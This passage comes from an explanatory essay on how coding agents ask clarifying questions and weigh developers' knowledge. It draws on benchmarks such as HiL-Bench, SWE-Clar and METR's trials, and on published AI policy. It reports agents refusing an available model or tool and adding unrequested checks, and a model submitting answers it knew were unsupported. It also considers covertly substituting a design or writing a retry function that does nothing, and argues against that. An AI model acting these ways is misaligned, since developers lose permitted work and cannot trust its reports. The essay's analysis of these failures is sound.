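| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |

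On software tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9% when the models had to decide what to ask. Much of the drop occurred because they had to resolve every blocker to pass. If a task has four blockers and an agent has an independent 35% chance of resolving each, it resolves all four only 1.5% of the time. With a 61% chance, it resolves all four about 14% of the time. The models were poor at asking, but their recall was not as bad as their pass rates suggest.

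Missing information is also much less of a problem in ordinary requests than in HiL-Bench. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with shortened requests, agents could apparently often work out what was missing or manage without it. HiL-Bench deliberately excludes such gaps, so it measures how agents cope with gaps only a person can fill, but not how often those gaps occur.

### How GPT, Gemini and Claude failed

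The two GPT models asked the fewest questions, between 1.0 and 1.8 per task. Over half of these were relevant, but the models often failed to detect that they needed to ask. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge, apparently without detecting that this changed the task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any other model, but many were too broad to get an answer. On software tasks, it asked only 2.7 questions per task and missed almost two thirds of the blockers.

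Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on database tasks and the worst on software tasks, where only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues emphasise that it sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When Claude had no way to ask questions, this happened in 9 of the 20 database failures (45%) in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When it could ask, this happened in 8 of 20 (40%). These cases show that Claude doesn't always ask when it recognises a gap, but there are too few to establish how often this happens.

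### Newer models and everyday harnesses

These results are now out of date. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed the following scores on 5 December 2026. They appear to be pass rates over three attempts, with software and database tasks combined.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
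| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a combined score of only 24% in the original study, so something about the evaluation has probably changed. But even within the leaderboard, the improvement is large. The top two models now do about as well as some of the April models did with full information. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so companies may have trained newer models on them or on similar ones. The leaderboard doesn't show how the new models do with full information, so it is unclear how much poor questions contribute to their remaining failures.

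How often agents ask also depends on the harness. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in products that developers use. With default settings, agents rarely asked, partly because some harnesses discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. When the researchers added a question tool and detailed instructions about asking, the pass rate rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

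Codex responded best to strong wording, such as a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code improved when the researchers told it not to rely on answers implied by the codebase. That rule works on HiL-Bench because the codebase never contains the answers. It would be a bad rule in ordinary work, because an agent following it would ask about the date format even when every existing export uses the same one.

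### Looking before asking

An agent often can't tell what to ask until it has looked at the project. A request to count overcrowded schools seems clear until the agent opens the database and finds nothing that defines or records overcrowding.

Trinh and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks. Its questions resolved 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, run queries and look up business rules, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the question tool. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the description itself. The test covered one model and no software tasks, but the difference is large and has an obvious explanation.

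Looking at the code first also avoids unnecessary questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that several models asked about shortened bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and averaged 4.0 questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and averaged 6.0, including some that the code could have answered. The two models gained almost the same amount of information by the paper's measure. When Qwen asked which files to change, it often searched for them anyway after getting the answer, so the question wasted the developer's time.

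### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, equal to the share of blockers it had resolved. It earned nothing for completing the task.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose. A model trained only on database tasks asked better questions on software tasks too, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. However, each test set had only 30 tasks.

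The reward is generous towards doubtful questions. In a task with four blockers, a successful question earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55 in total. If a question has probability *p* of success, it is worth asking when

0.55*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0

which means when *p* is above about 15%. A model that maximises this reward would therefore ask even when it expected about five out of six questions to be useless. Few developers would accept that. Every training task also had blockers, so the model never practised recognising a request that was already complete.

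### Which missing information matters most

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which kinds of missing information do the most harm. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports to create 700 incomplete versions, then gave these to an agent that couldn't ask questions. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the full reports.

The researchers used Shapley values to divide the effect among the kinds of information. An item's Shapley value is how much it adds, averaged over every order in which the items could arrive. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither the error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with the message alone, 30% with the expected behaviour alone, and 44% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17. The value for the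 expected behaviour is the average of 10 and 4, or 7. The two values add up to the total gain of 24 points.

The researchers couldn't test every combination on every bug, so they fitted statistical models to the 700 results and used those models to calculate the values. The table's first column of figures gives each kind's share of the total. The other columns show how GPT-5 and CLARITI, a small model described below, divided their questions among the kinds.

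| Kind of information | Share of total effect | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of failure | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Versions and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

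The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. It also differs from Kim and colleagues' results, in which stating the correct behaviour helped more than reproduction steps or environment details. One possible reason for the difference is that *Asking What Matters* used a single, fairly weak agent, limited to 30 steps. A stronger agent can often run the program and see the error itself, so it depends less on someone pasting the message. The ranking also comes from bug reports, so it is of little use for a new feature such as the shop's CSV export, which has no error message yet.

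### Questions that a developer can answer

A question about something important is useless if the developer can't answer it. The same researchers compared the answerable and unanswerable questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked. They counted a question as answerable if the shortened bug report lacked the answer but the full report contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the developer could see or do, such as sharing an error trace, while unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internals, such as the order its components run in.

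The researchers then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask important questions that people could answer. On 250 incomplete bug reports, an agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs when it received answers to CLARITI's questions and 35.6% when it received answers to GPT-5's. The difference is only three bugs, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The agent fixed 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full reports. When the researchers left answerability out of CLARITI's training, the agent fixed only 24.4%.

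CLARITI had to ask its questions before anyone had explored the repository, so some questions that count as good in this study are wrong for an agent with tools. One recommended example is a request for the person to run `pytest -v` and share the output, but a coding agent should normally run that command itself.

The shop's export shows how two questions about the same gap can differ. Nobody has decided whether the file should contain all orders or only those that match the filters on the page. A poor question would be:

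> Can you give me more details about how the export should work?

The developer has to guess what the agent needs and may write three paragraphs without mentioning filters. HiL-Bench's tool would reject this question as too broad. A better one would be:

> Should the CSV contain all orders, or only those that match the current filters? The customer export contains every customer. I suggest the filtered orders, because a full export would have about 200,000 rows.

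The developer can answer this question in one word, but the agent could write it only after reading the customer export and finding out how many orders there are. The suggestion helps because nobody has decided yet, but the developer can still reject it. Asking whether to build the file "before or after pagination" might concern the same choice, but a developer who has never read that code may not know what the answer would change.

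### What the other benchmarks add

How much asking helps depends heavily on how easily an agent can manage without the answer. The table shows success rates from three studies, which are not directly comparable because their tasks and scoring differ.

| Study and model | No questions | With questions | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% at most | 9.4% | 69.1% |
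| *Ask or Assume?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested how well 11 agents ask questions when they have no repository to search. They made 750 short programming problems ambiguous in three ways each, which gave 2,250 tasks, and told the agents to ask for clarification. ClarEval therefore doesn't test whether an agent would ask unprompted or look for the answer first. Its distinctive measure is the number of turns an agent needs to recover a missing requirement. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, in an average of 1.5 turns each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64%, in an average of 2.4.

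GPT-5-Coder tended to combine several questions in one message. Qwen might ask about the data type, wait for the answer and only then find that it also needed the sort order. In HiL-Bench, each question can resolve only one blocker, so combining questions earns no credit. An agent trained on HiL-Bench might learn to interrupt a developer four times when one message would do.

Ambig-SWE also tests whether agents avoid asking questions when they already have enough information. It gives them a mixture of complete and shortened bug reports based on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the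 three prompts tested. But the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may have penalised agents that explored before asking. The results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, changed how a coding agent decides to ask by adding a second agent that watches its progress for signs of missing information. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), this arrangement solved 69.4% of incomplete SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask. Claude asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three each time. Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% but asked on 87% of tasks, averaging nearly nine questions.

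That result looks much better than HiL-Bench's partly because Claude could solve over half of the tasks without asking anything. *CONTRA* (2026) argues that methods like this one still miss many necessary questions because they leave the decision to the model. CONTRA searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out unnecessary ones. On a benchmark of programming problems with a limit of five questions, it had the highest F1 of the methods compared for all four agents tested, including one using GPT-5.5.

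In October, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 larger projects, based on software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could spend unlimited time inspecting the supplied files and questioning a simulated client, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67% of the projects.

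SWE-Clar found that agents stopped asking too early. In typical conversations, they obtained 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements in full, depending on the model. In a separate test of whether agents had understood the client, 3–6% of their answers were wrong even about requirements the client had fully explained.

SWE-Clar provides the clearest evidence on when to ask. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of projects when it asked all its questions before coding, but 26% when it could alternate between asking and coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the rates were 39% and 13%. The researchers suggest that agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. In *Ask or Assume?*, the more successful pair of agents asked mostly in the early and middle stages, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late. Together with the HiL-Bench test, these results support exploring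 the project first and asking before much code depends on the answer. If the agent finds a new gap later, it should still ask, and then check which parts of its code rely on the old assumption.

### Developers who always know the answer

Simulated people answered the questions in all of these experiments, and they were easier to work with than real developers. They replied at once and never tired of questions. HiL-Bench's simulated human also had an exact answer to every blocker, because the researchers rejected blockers without one. A real developer might be in a meeting, might not know which dates the accountants' software accepts, or might never have thought about a row limit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user in Ambig-SWE may be more cooperative than real ones, although it could reply that it didn't have the information.

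Simulated people can also be wrong. In SWE-Clar, a second model reviewed the simulated client's replies before the agent received them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those 561 contained errors. About 10% of the 561 were still wrong after review. The simulated client made these errors even though it had the complete requirements, whereas real clients often answer from memory without anyone checking their replies.

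A real person may be more helpful in other ways, because they can ask what the agent means by a vague question or mention a problem it hasn't noticed. HiL-Bench's tool answers a vague question only with "irrelevant question". The benchmarks may therefore underestimate how much an agent could learn from an ordinary conversation. They may also overestimate how reliably a well-aimed question gets a correct answer.

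None of these studies measured the developer's time, which is needed to apply the cost rule when comparing asking with guessing. Ask-F1 weights a question that takes five seconds to answer the same as one that requires a call to the accountants. It also weights all blockers equally, though giving the wrong people access to customers' addresses matters far more than a wrong column heading. A trial with developers working on their own projects could record how long each answer took, whether it was correct, and how many questions developers received before they stopped reading them carefully.

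## Weighing the developer's knowledge against the assistant's

Simulated developers nearly always give the right answer, but a real developer may be wrong, and the assistant may have good reason to think so. The assistant may also be wrong because it lacks a fact the developer has known for years. How much weight each view deserves depends largely on the subject.

The developer usually knows more than the assistant about a project's history and purpose. Suppose a shop's customer export has an empty fourth column. The assistant may take it for a leftover, while the developer remembers that a wholesaler's program finds the fifth column by its position, so removing the empty one would break the import. The developer may also know that the team tried emailing exports last year and gave up, or that the orders page will move to a new system in January. The assistant can search the whole repository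 without finding any of this.

The assistant's advantage is that its training data covers more languages, libraries and published faults than any developer could read about. It may recognise that building a query by joining pieces of text lets an attacker insert SQL commands, even if the developer has written queries that way for years without trouble.

| Claim | Who probably knows better | What could settle it |
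|---|---|---|
| A wholesaler depends on the empty column | The developer | The wholesaler |
| The team tried emailing exports and gave up | The developer | An old pull request, if there is one |
| The orders page moves in January | The developer | The team's plans |
| This query lets an attacker insert SQL commands | The assistant | A harmless test input |
| This library version has a flaw published in 2024 | The assistant | A public list of security flaws |
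| The library had a new release last week | The developer | The package registry |

These are only tendencies. A developer who joined last month may know less about the emailed exports than an agent that has just read the old pull requests. If the source in the last column is quick to consult, checking it removes the need to decide whom to trust.

### Naur's argument

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers' understanding of a program matters more than its code or documentation. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

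In Naur's main example, one group had written a good compiler and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first. In several major cases, the second group still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have ruined its simple structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the second compiler without such help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the new programmers' additions had made it ineffective.

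According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know more than documentation can convey about how the program corresponds to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to fit in a new demand. Fitting in a new demand means seeing how it resembles what the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce this kind of recognition to rules, just as nobody could write rules for recognising a face. He concluded that recovering the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team should generally rewrite the program from scratch.

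The compiler story shows only that the second group failed to use knowledge that somebody had written down, not that such knowledge can't be written down. By Naur's own account, the documentation discussed at length the facilities that the group overlooked. Coding agents sometimes fail in the same way. The agent that changed Tiktoken left out the repair for malformed text, although a comment in the existing code explained it.

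In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts much of Naur's view but argues that agents can build theories too. He points to their logs, in which they form a hypothesis about a system, test it and revise it, and says they sometimes find a bug before he does. He also thinks Naur overstated the case for rewriting large programs. CodeUtopia's *in defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) replies that Naur's advice to rewrite may work better for single components, which are easier to rewrite.

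Goedecke concedes that agents can't retain a theory, so every session starts from the text alone. He rejects about 80% of his own agents' output after a quick look because it doesn't fit his picture of the system. Only about 10% reaches a pull request. These are one engineer's estimates, but they show that he still relies heavily on what he knows.

Others reject Naur's premise that the theory has to stay in people's heads. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that, because agents remember nothing between sessions, a program's theory must be kept mainly in its code, where people can inspect and run it. In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) builds on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's idea of writing programs as essays, with the code set among the explanations. Burke's programming language, notlob, keeps explanation, code and tests in one file. He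 does not test whether this helps agents, leaving that for future work.

Teams could write down far more than they do. But running code shows what it does and often not why. A two-second delay runs the same way whether it prevents lost orders or is left over from someone's debugging. If nobody has recorded the reason for the delay, the assistant has to get it from a person, whether or not Naur was right that some knowledge can never be written down.

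### What developers reply to agents' review comments

Developers often give such reasons when an agent criticises their code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, July 2026) studied 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex made while reviewing pull requests in 341 Python projects. Developers or other participants had marked about 71% of the comments as resolved. Of the 15,652 still open, 655 had a reply from the pull request's author, and the researchers examined a sample of 470 of these discussions.

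Two of the researchers sorted the discussions by what the developer had said, creating the categories as they went. Their labels for 200 discussions agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Both then labeled the remaining discussions and settled their differences by talking. The table separates core developers, the most active 20% in each project, from everyone else.

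| What the developer did | All 470 | Core developers (284) | Others (186) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 114 | 54 (19%) | 60 (32%) |
| Defended an intentional design decision | 112 | 81 (29%) | 31 (17%) |
| Called the suggestion incorrect | 67 | 32 (11%) | 35 (19%) |
| Disagreed with it or questioned it | 39 | 25 (9%) | 14 (8%) |
| Pointed out that the code already dealt with it | 12 | 9 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
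| Something else, such as postponing the change | 126 | 83 (29%) | 43 (23%) |

In 64 of the 112 cases where a developer defended a design decision, the developer said that the code met a need specific to the project. In one, an agent had suggested a different way of recording log messages, and the developer explained that the messages were meant to go to the output stream of Docker, the system running the program. In another 37, the agent had criticised behaviour that the developer wanted. The remaining 11 were matters of preference.

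Core developers defended their designs more often than others did. The researchers attribute this to a deeper understanding of the project, which is plausible, but people may also be more attached to decisions they made themselves.

A developer's reply doesn't prove the developer right. Cynthia and colleagues classified what developers said without checking who was correct. Their sample also comes from the roughly 1% of comments that stayed open and drew a reply from the pull request's author, so it can't show how often agents misjudge a design. Even in this group, developers accepted about a quarter of the comments.

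An assistant can check some of these replies itself. One developer replied that the code already handled the reported problem four lines above. The agent could have confirmed this in seconds and withdrawn its comment. It is harder to check where a team intended its log messages to go, but the developer who wrote the code is in a good position to know.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

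In early 2025, METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew very well, having worked on them for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, and the developers took 19% longer when it was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

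That figure is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but their comments about unwritten knowledge are still useful. One said that a particular line had to stay for "this weird case of backwards compatibility", but the model lacked information about the data the code would meet, and this was very hard to convey to it. Another compared AI to a new contributor and said that it didn't make its edits in the right place.

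Becker and colleagues list this missing knowledge among five factors that probably contributed to the 19% slowdown. Their evidence for this factor comes from developers' reports, so nobody knows how much of the slowdown it explains.

When developers worked on something unfamiliar, the assistant often supplied knowledge they lacked. One developer had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another asked Cursor how the project tested outdated functions, and it found a helper function the developer hadn't known about. Developers also seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best, although the researchers had familiarity ratings for only about half the tasks.

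The developers knew the code well but misjudged their own speed. After the trial, they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. An assistant should therefore give more weight to a developer's account of why a line exists than to their sense of how long something takes, which could be measured.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero. The true speedup is probably larger, because 30–50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

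In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the first trial showed that such estimates can be far off. These later figures don't measure how often missing local knowledge still causes trouble.

### When an assistant trusts its defaults too much

An assistant can also give too little weight to what the developer says. In 2.44% of breakdowns, an agent followed its defaults instead of an explicit request, which Tang and colleagues call "default-driven override."

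One agent refused to use gpt-oss:20b, an AI model available to the developer. The researchers attribute such refusals to outdated knowledge of which models exist. Another agent declined to take a screenshot even though it had access to Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. Others added checks to scripts that developers wanted to keep minimal, although the data had already passed validation.

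The true share may be higher than 2.44%, because some agents in the much larger category of failure to follow instructions may also have been falling back on a default. Episodes went into that category when an agent ignored a clear instruction and the log contained no more specific explanation.

The screenshot case is the easiest to prevent, because an agent can look at its list of tools before saying that it can't do something. The extra checks followed good general practice, but the developer had local knowledge that the input had already been checked.

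### Claims about things newer than the training data

Refusing to use gpt-oss:20b makes sense only if a model's failure to recognise a name is evidence that the thing doesn't exist. This is true for old and well-known things. If a developer mentions a standard Python function the assistant doesn't recognise, the developer has probably misremembered the name, because a real one would appear thousands of times in the training data.

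A model won't recognise something that came out after its training cutoff, so that failure is no evidence of whether the thing exists. Until the assistant checks, the developer's word is the only evidence available. Claims about recent releases, renamed functions, prices and security fixes therefore deserve particular deference. For example, an assistant may have correct information about a flaw in a library but none about the fix its maintainers released last month.

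The same caution applies to the months just before the cutoff. An assistant may also not know today's date unless the harness supplies it, so it can underestimate how much it has missed.

When a developer uses a name the assistant doesn't recognize, the assistant should usually try it or look it up. A wrong model name will normally produce an error and do no harm. Installing an unfamiliar package is riskier, because a package can exist and still be malicious. Some of what the assistant knows will also still be true after a new release. If a developer says that the latest version of a database library makes it safe to build queries by joining text, the assistant should read the release notes before relying on that claim.

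### How far an answer should change the assistant's mind

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The probabilities in this example are invented, and no assistant could estimate them so precisely.

Suppose the shop's code waits two seconds between two requests to a courier company. The assistant is 70% sure that the delay is a mistake, but the developer says to keep it. If the delay is needed, there is a 90% chance that the developer would say this. If it is a mistake, the chance is still 40%, because people often defend code they are used to. Let *M* mean that the delay is a mistake and *K* that the developer says to keep it. Then

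P(*M* | *K*) = (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.55 ≈ 0.51

The assistant's confidence falls from 70% to about 51%, so it should now regard the question as open.

Suppose the developer had instead said, "Keep it, because the courier's system drops the second request if it arrives within two seconds." A developer might give a specific reason like this 60% of the time if the delay is needed, since some people remember that code matters but forget why. If the delay is a mistake, the chance is only 10%. The assistant's confidence then falls to

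(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

The specific reason is stronger evidence than a plain "keep it". A developer who is right is six times as likely to give that reason as one who is wrong, but only 2.25 times as likely to say just "keep it". The calculation starts again from 70% because the instruction and the reason came in one message. Starting from 51% would count the instruction twice, since that figure already accounts for it.

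The same method shows how much it matters who is speaking, and how little bare repetition adds.

| What the assistant hears | Chance if the delay is needed | Chance if it is a mistake | Confidence that it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it", from someone new to the project | 90% | 80% | 70% → 67% |
| "Keep it", from the developer in the example | 90% | 40% | 70% → 51% |
| "Keep it", from the person who wrote the delay | 90% | 20% | 70% → 34% |
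| The specific reason about the courier | 60% | 10% | 70% → 28% |
| A second "keep it" from the developer in the example | 95% | 90% | 51% → 50% |

A developer who has said "keep it" once will nearly always say it again, whether or not they are right. If the assistant treated each repetition as independent evidence, its confidence would fall to 32% after the second assertion and 17% after the third, and three assertions without reasons would persuade it more than a real explanation.

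The assistant's initial confidence matters too. It may start at 70% because public code contains many forgotten delays, but 40% might be fairer in a carefully reviewed project. Starting from 40%, a plain "keep it" would lower its confidence to 23%.

The assistant can also check a specific reason. For example, the courier's current documentation might show that the company removed the two-second limit last year. The assistant would then be right that the shop no longer needs the delay, even though the developer was right about why it was there.

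Bayes' rule applies only to questions of fact. In one of the review discussions, an agent suggested handling a missing value, and the developer replied that the team would "like the runtime error instead". The developer was choosing how the program should behave, so the assistant has no probability to update.

Even on a question of fact, the harm each mistake would do also matters, as in the earlier cost rule. Lost courier bookings would probably hurt the shop far more than two-second waits, so the delay should stay until someone has checked, even at 70% confidence that it is unnecessary.

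## Responding when the developer insists on an approach

A coding assistant may check everything it can, consider the developer's reasons and still think the developer is wrong. How the disagreement should end depends on what it is about. The table lists four kinds of disagreement, with examples from the online shop.

| Disagreement about | Example | Who decides | What the assistant owes the developer |
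|---|---|---|---|
| A testable fact | Whether the payment provider discards duplicate requests | Neither of them: the test result settles it | A check, and an honest report even if the assistant was wrong |
| A design choice with costs on both sides | Whether an export runs while the page waits or in the background | The developer | A clear account of the costs, then its best work on the chosen design |
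| A rule the team is entitled to set | Payment code needs a second reviewer | The team | Compliance, and a warning if a request would break the rule |
| A choice that would harm other people | Letting anyone on the staff download customers' addresses | Not the developer alone | An open refusal of that part, and help with the rest |

A developer and a coding assistant may both have their facts right and still disagree about what matters more in a design. The developer should then decide, because the developer will have to maintain the code and answer for it.

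The team doesn't have to justify its rules to the assistant, but a single developer can't always waive them. If a developer asks an agent to merge payment code without the required second review, the agent should point out the rule and leave the merge to someone who is authorized to grant an exception.

Developers can accept risks for themselves and often for their company, but not for customers who know nothing about the decision. The assistant can't decide what the shop does either, but it can decide whether to write that part of the code.

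One request can involve several of these disagreements. If a developer wants the shop to retry failed payments, the number of retries is a design choice, but whether a retry can charge a customer twice is a question of fact. The assistant should answer that question first, because the answer may resolve the whole disagreement.

### From an objection to finished work

Suppose the developer wants the CSV export to run while staff wait for the page to respond, but the assistant would rather run it in the background and email a link to the file.

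The assistant first checks the facts behind its objection. A trial export of 200,000 orders takes 20 seconds, and the server is set to stop any request after 30 seconds. The developer's version therefore works today, but it will start failing at about 300,000 orders if the export time grows in proportion to the number of orders.

The assistant then states its objection once, with the evidence, the likely consequence and an alternative:

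> Exporting all 200,000 orders takes 20 seconds, and the server stops requests after 30. The export will probably start to fail at about 300,000 orders. I could run it in the background and email a link instead. Do you want that, or should I keep the export on the page?

The developer replies that the team tried emailing exports last year and gave up, so the export should stay on the page. The assistant should now build the developer's version as well as it can. It should not argue again in every reply, because repetition adds little evidence, whether it comes from the assistant or the developer.

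Finally, the assistant records the concern in the pull request:

> The export runs while the page waits. It took 20 seconds for 200,000 orders, and the server's limit is 30 seconds. It's worth measuring again at about 250,000 orders.

A reviewer who missed the conversation can learn from this what the risk is and when it will matter, which they couldn't learn from a note that the developer rejected the assistant's advice.

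The assistant should raise the matter again if it has new evidence or the stakes have risen. For example, a later trial might take 28 seconds, or the developer might want to reuse the export for a tax report with a legal deadline. The assistant should begin with what has changed, so the developer doesn't think it is repeating the old argument.

A coding assistant should decline part of a task only when that part would break the law, require permission that the developer can't give, or seriously harm people who haven't agreed to the risk. Slow or unusual code is not a good enough reason. The assistant should decline before it starts editing that part and explain why, since the developer may be able to correct a fact it has wrong. It can still do the rest of the task.

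### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle disagreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with someone, or giving in to them, for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against it. Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". Users can override this rule, but only explicitly.

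The same edition compares the model to a conscientious employee. The model may push back politely when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's interests, while remaining "respectful of the user's final decisions".

Anthropic takes nearly the same position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and applies it to code. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object, but it "should nonetheless respect the wishes of the user" and attempt the fix they asked for. It may comply while honestly expressing disagreement, but it should not give deliberately vague answers to placate people. If an assistant expects a design to lose orders, calling it "an interesting approach" would break this rule.

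Anthropic and OpenAI differ more over harm to others. Claude's constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". It asks Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and whether those affected have consented. OpenAI also wants its models to disrupt people other than the user as little as possible. But it tells them to refuse only when its ranking of instructions requires it, which leaves less room for a model's own judgement. The two companies' models might therefore respond differently to a request that would cause customers moderate harm.

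### Why the assistant should not quietly build something else

An assistant that disagrees could also pretend to comply. For example, it could build the background export and describe it only as "the export", or write a retry function that never retries. Pretending is worse than complying or refusing, because it leaves the developer with a false belief about their software.

If the assistant complies, the developer has the requested code and knows about the risk. If it refuses, the developer knows that the work isn't done and can write the code or ask someone else. If it supplies a retry function that does nothing and doesn't say so, the developer may see payments keep failing, conclude that retries don't help, and spend a day looking for a fault at the payment provider.

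The assistant may also be wrong. If it objects openly, the developer can explain what it has missed, such as last year's failed emails. The developer has no chance to do that when the assistant substitutes its own approach without saying so, and the mistake may stay in the code until something breaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rule out quietly departing from an approach the developer insists on. OpenAI requires a model to keep to the agreed scope, even when going outside it seems better for the user, and to ask for approval if a wider scope would help. It also forbids models to pursue goals covertly. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic say that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. If it declines, it should be a "transparent conscientious objector", although it need not give its reasons.

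Claude's constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is asked to do. By that standard, an assistant that secretly replaces a developer's design is more responsible for the resulting faults than one that builds the design after objecting. Mentioning the change at the end of a long reply is better than hiding it, but the developer still has to undo work they didn't request.

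### A dispute over payment retries

Suppose customers sometimes see an error at the shop's checkout because the payment provider takes too long to reply. The developer tells the assistant, "Retry the payment call automatically, up to three times."

When the shop receives no reply, the request may never have reached the provider, or the provider may have charged the card and its reply got lost. The shop can't tell which from the missing reply alone. If the provider did charge the card, a retry could charge the customer again.

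A provider can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to a payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result instead of charging the card again. The assistant searches the shop's code and finds that the payment call sends no key. It also compares yesterday's log with the provider's list of charges.

"A retry could charge some customers twice," the assistant replies. "Yesterday, 10 of 1,000 payments timed out, but 4 of those 10 had gone through. Do you know whether the provider discards duplicates?"

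"It does," the developer answers. "We did this at my last company. Just add the retries."

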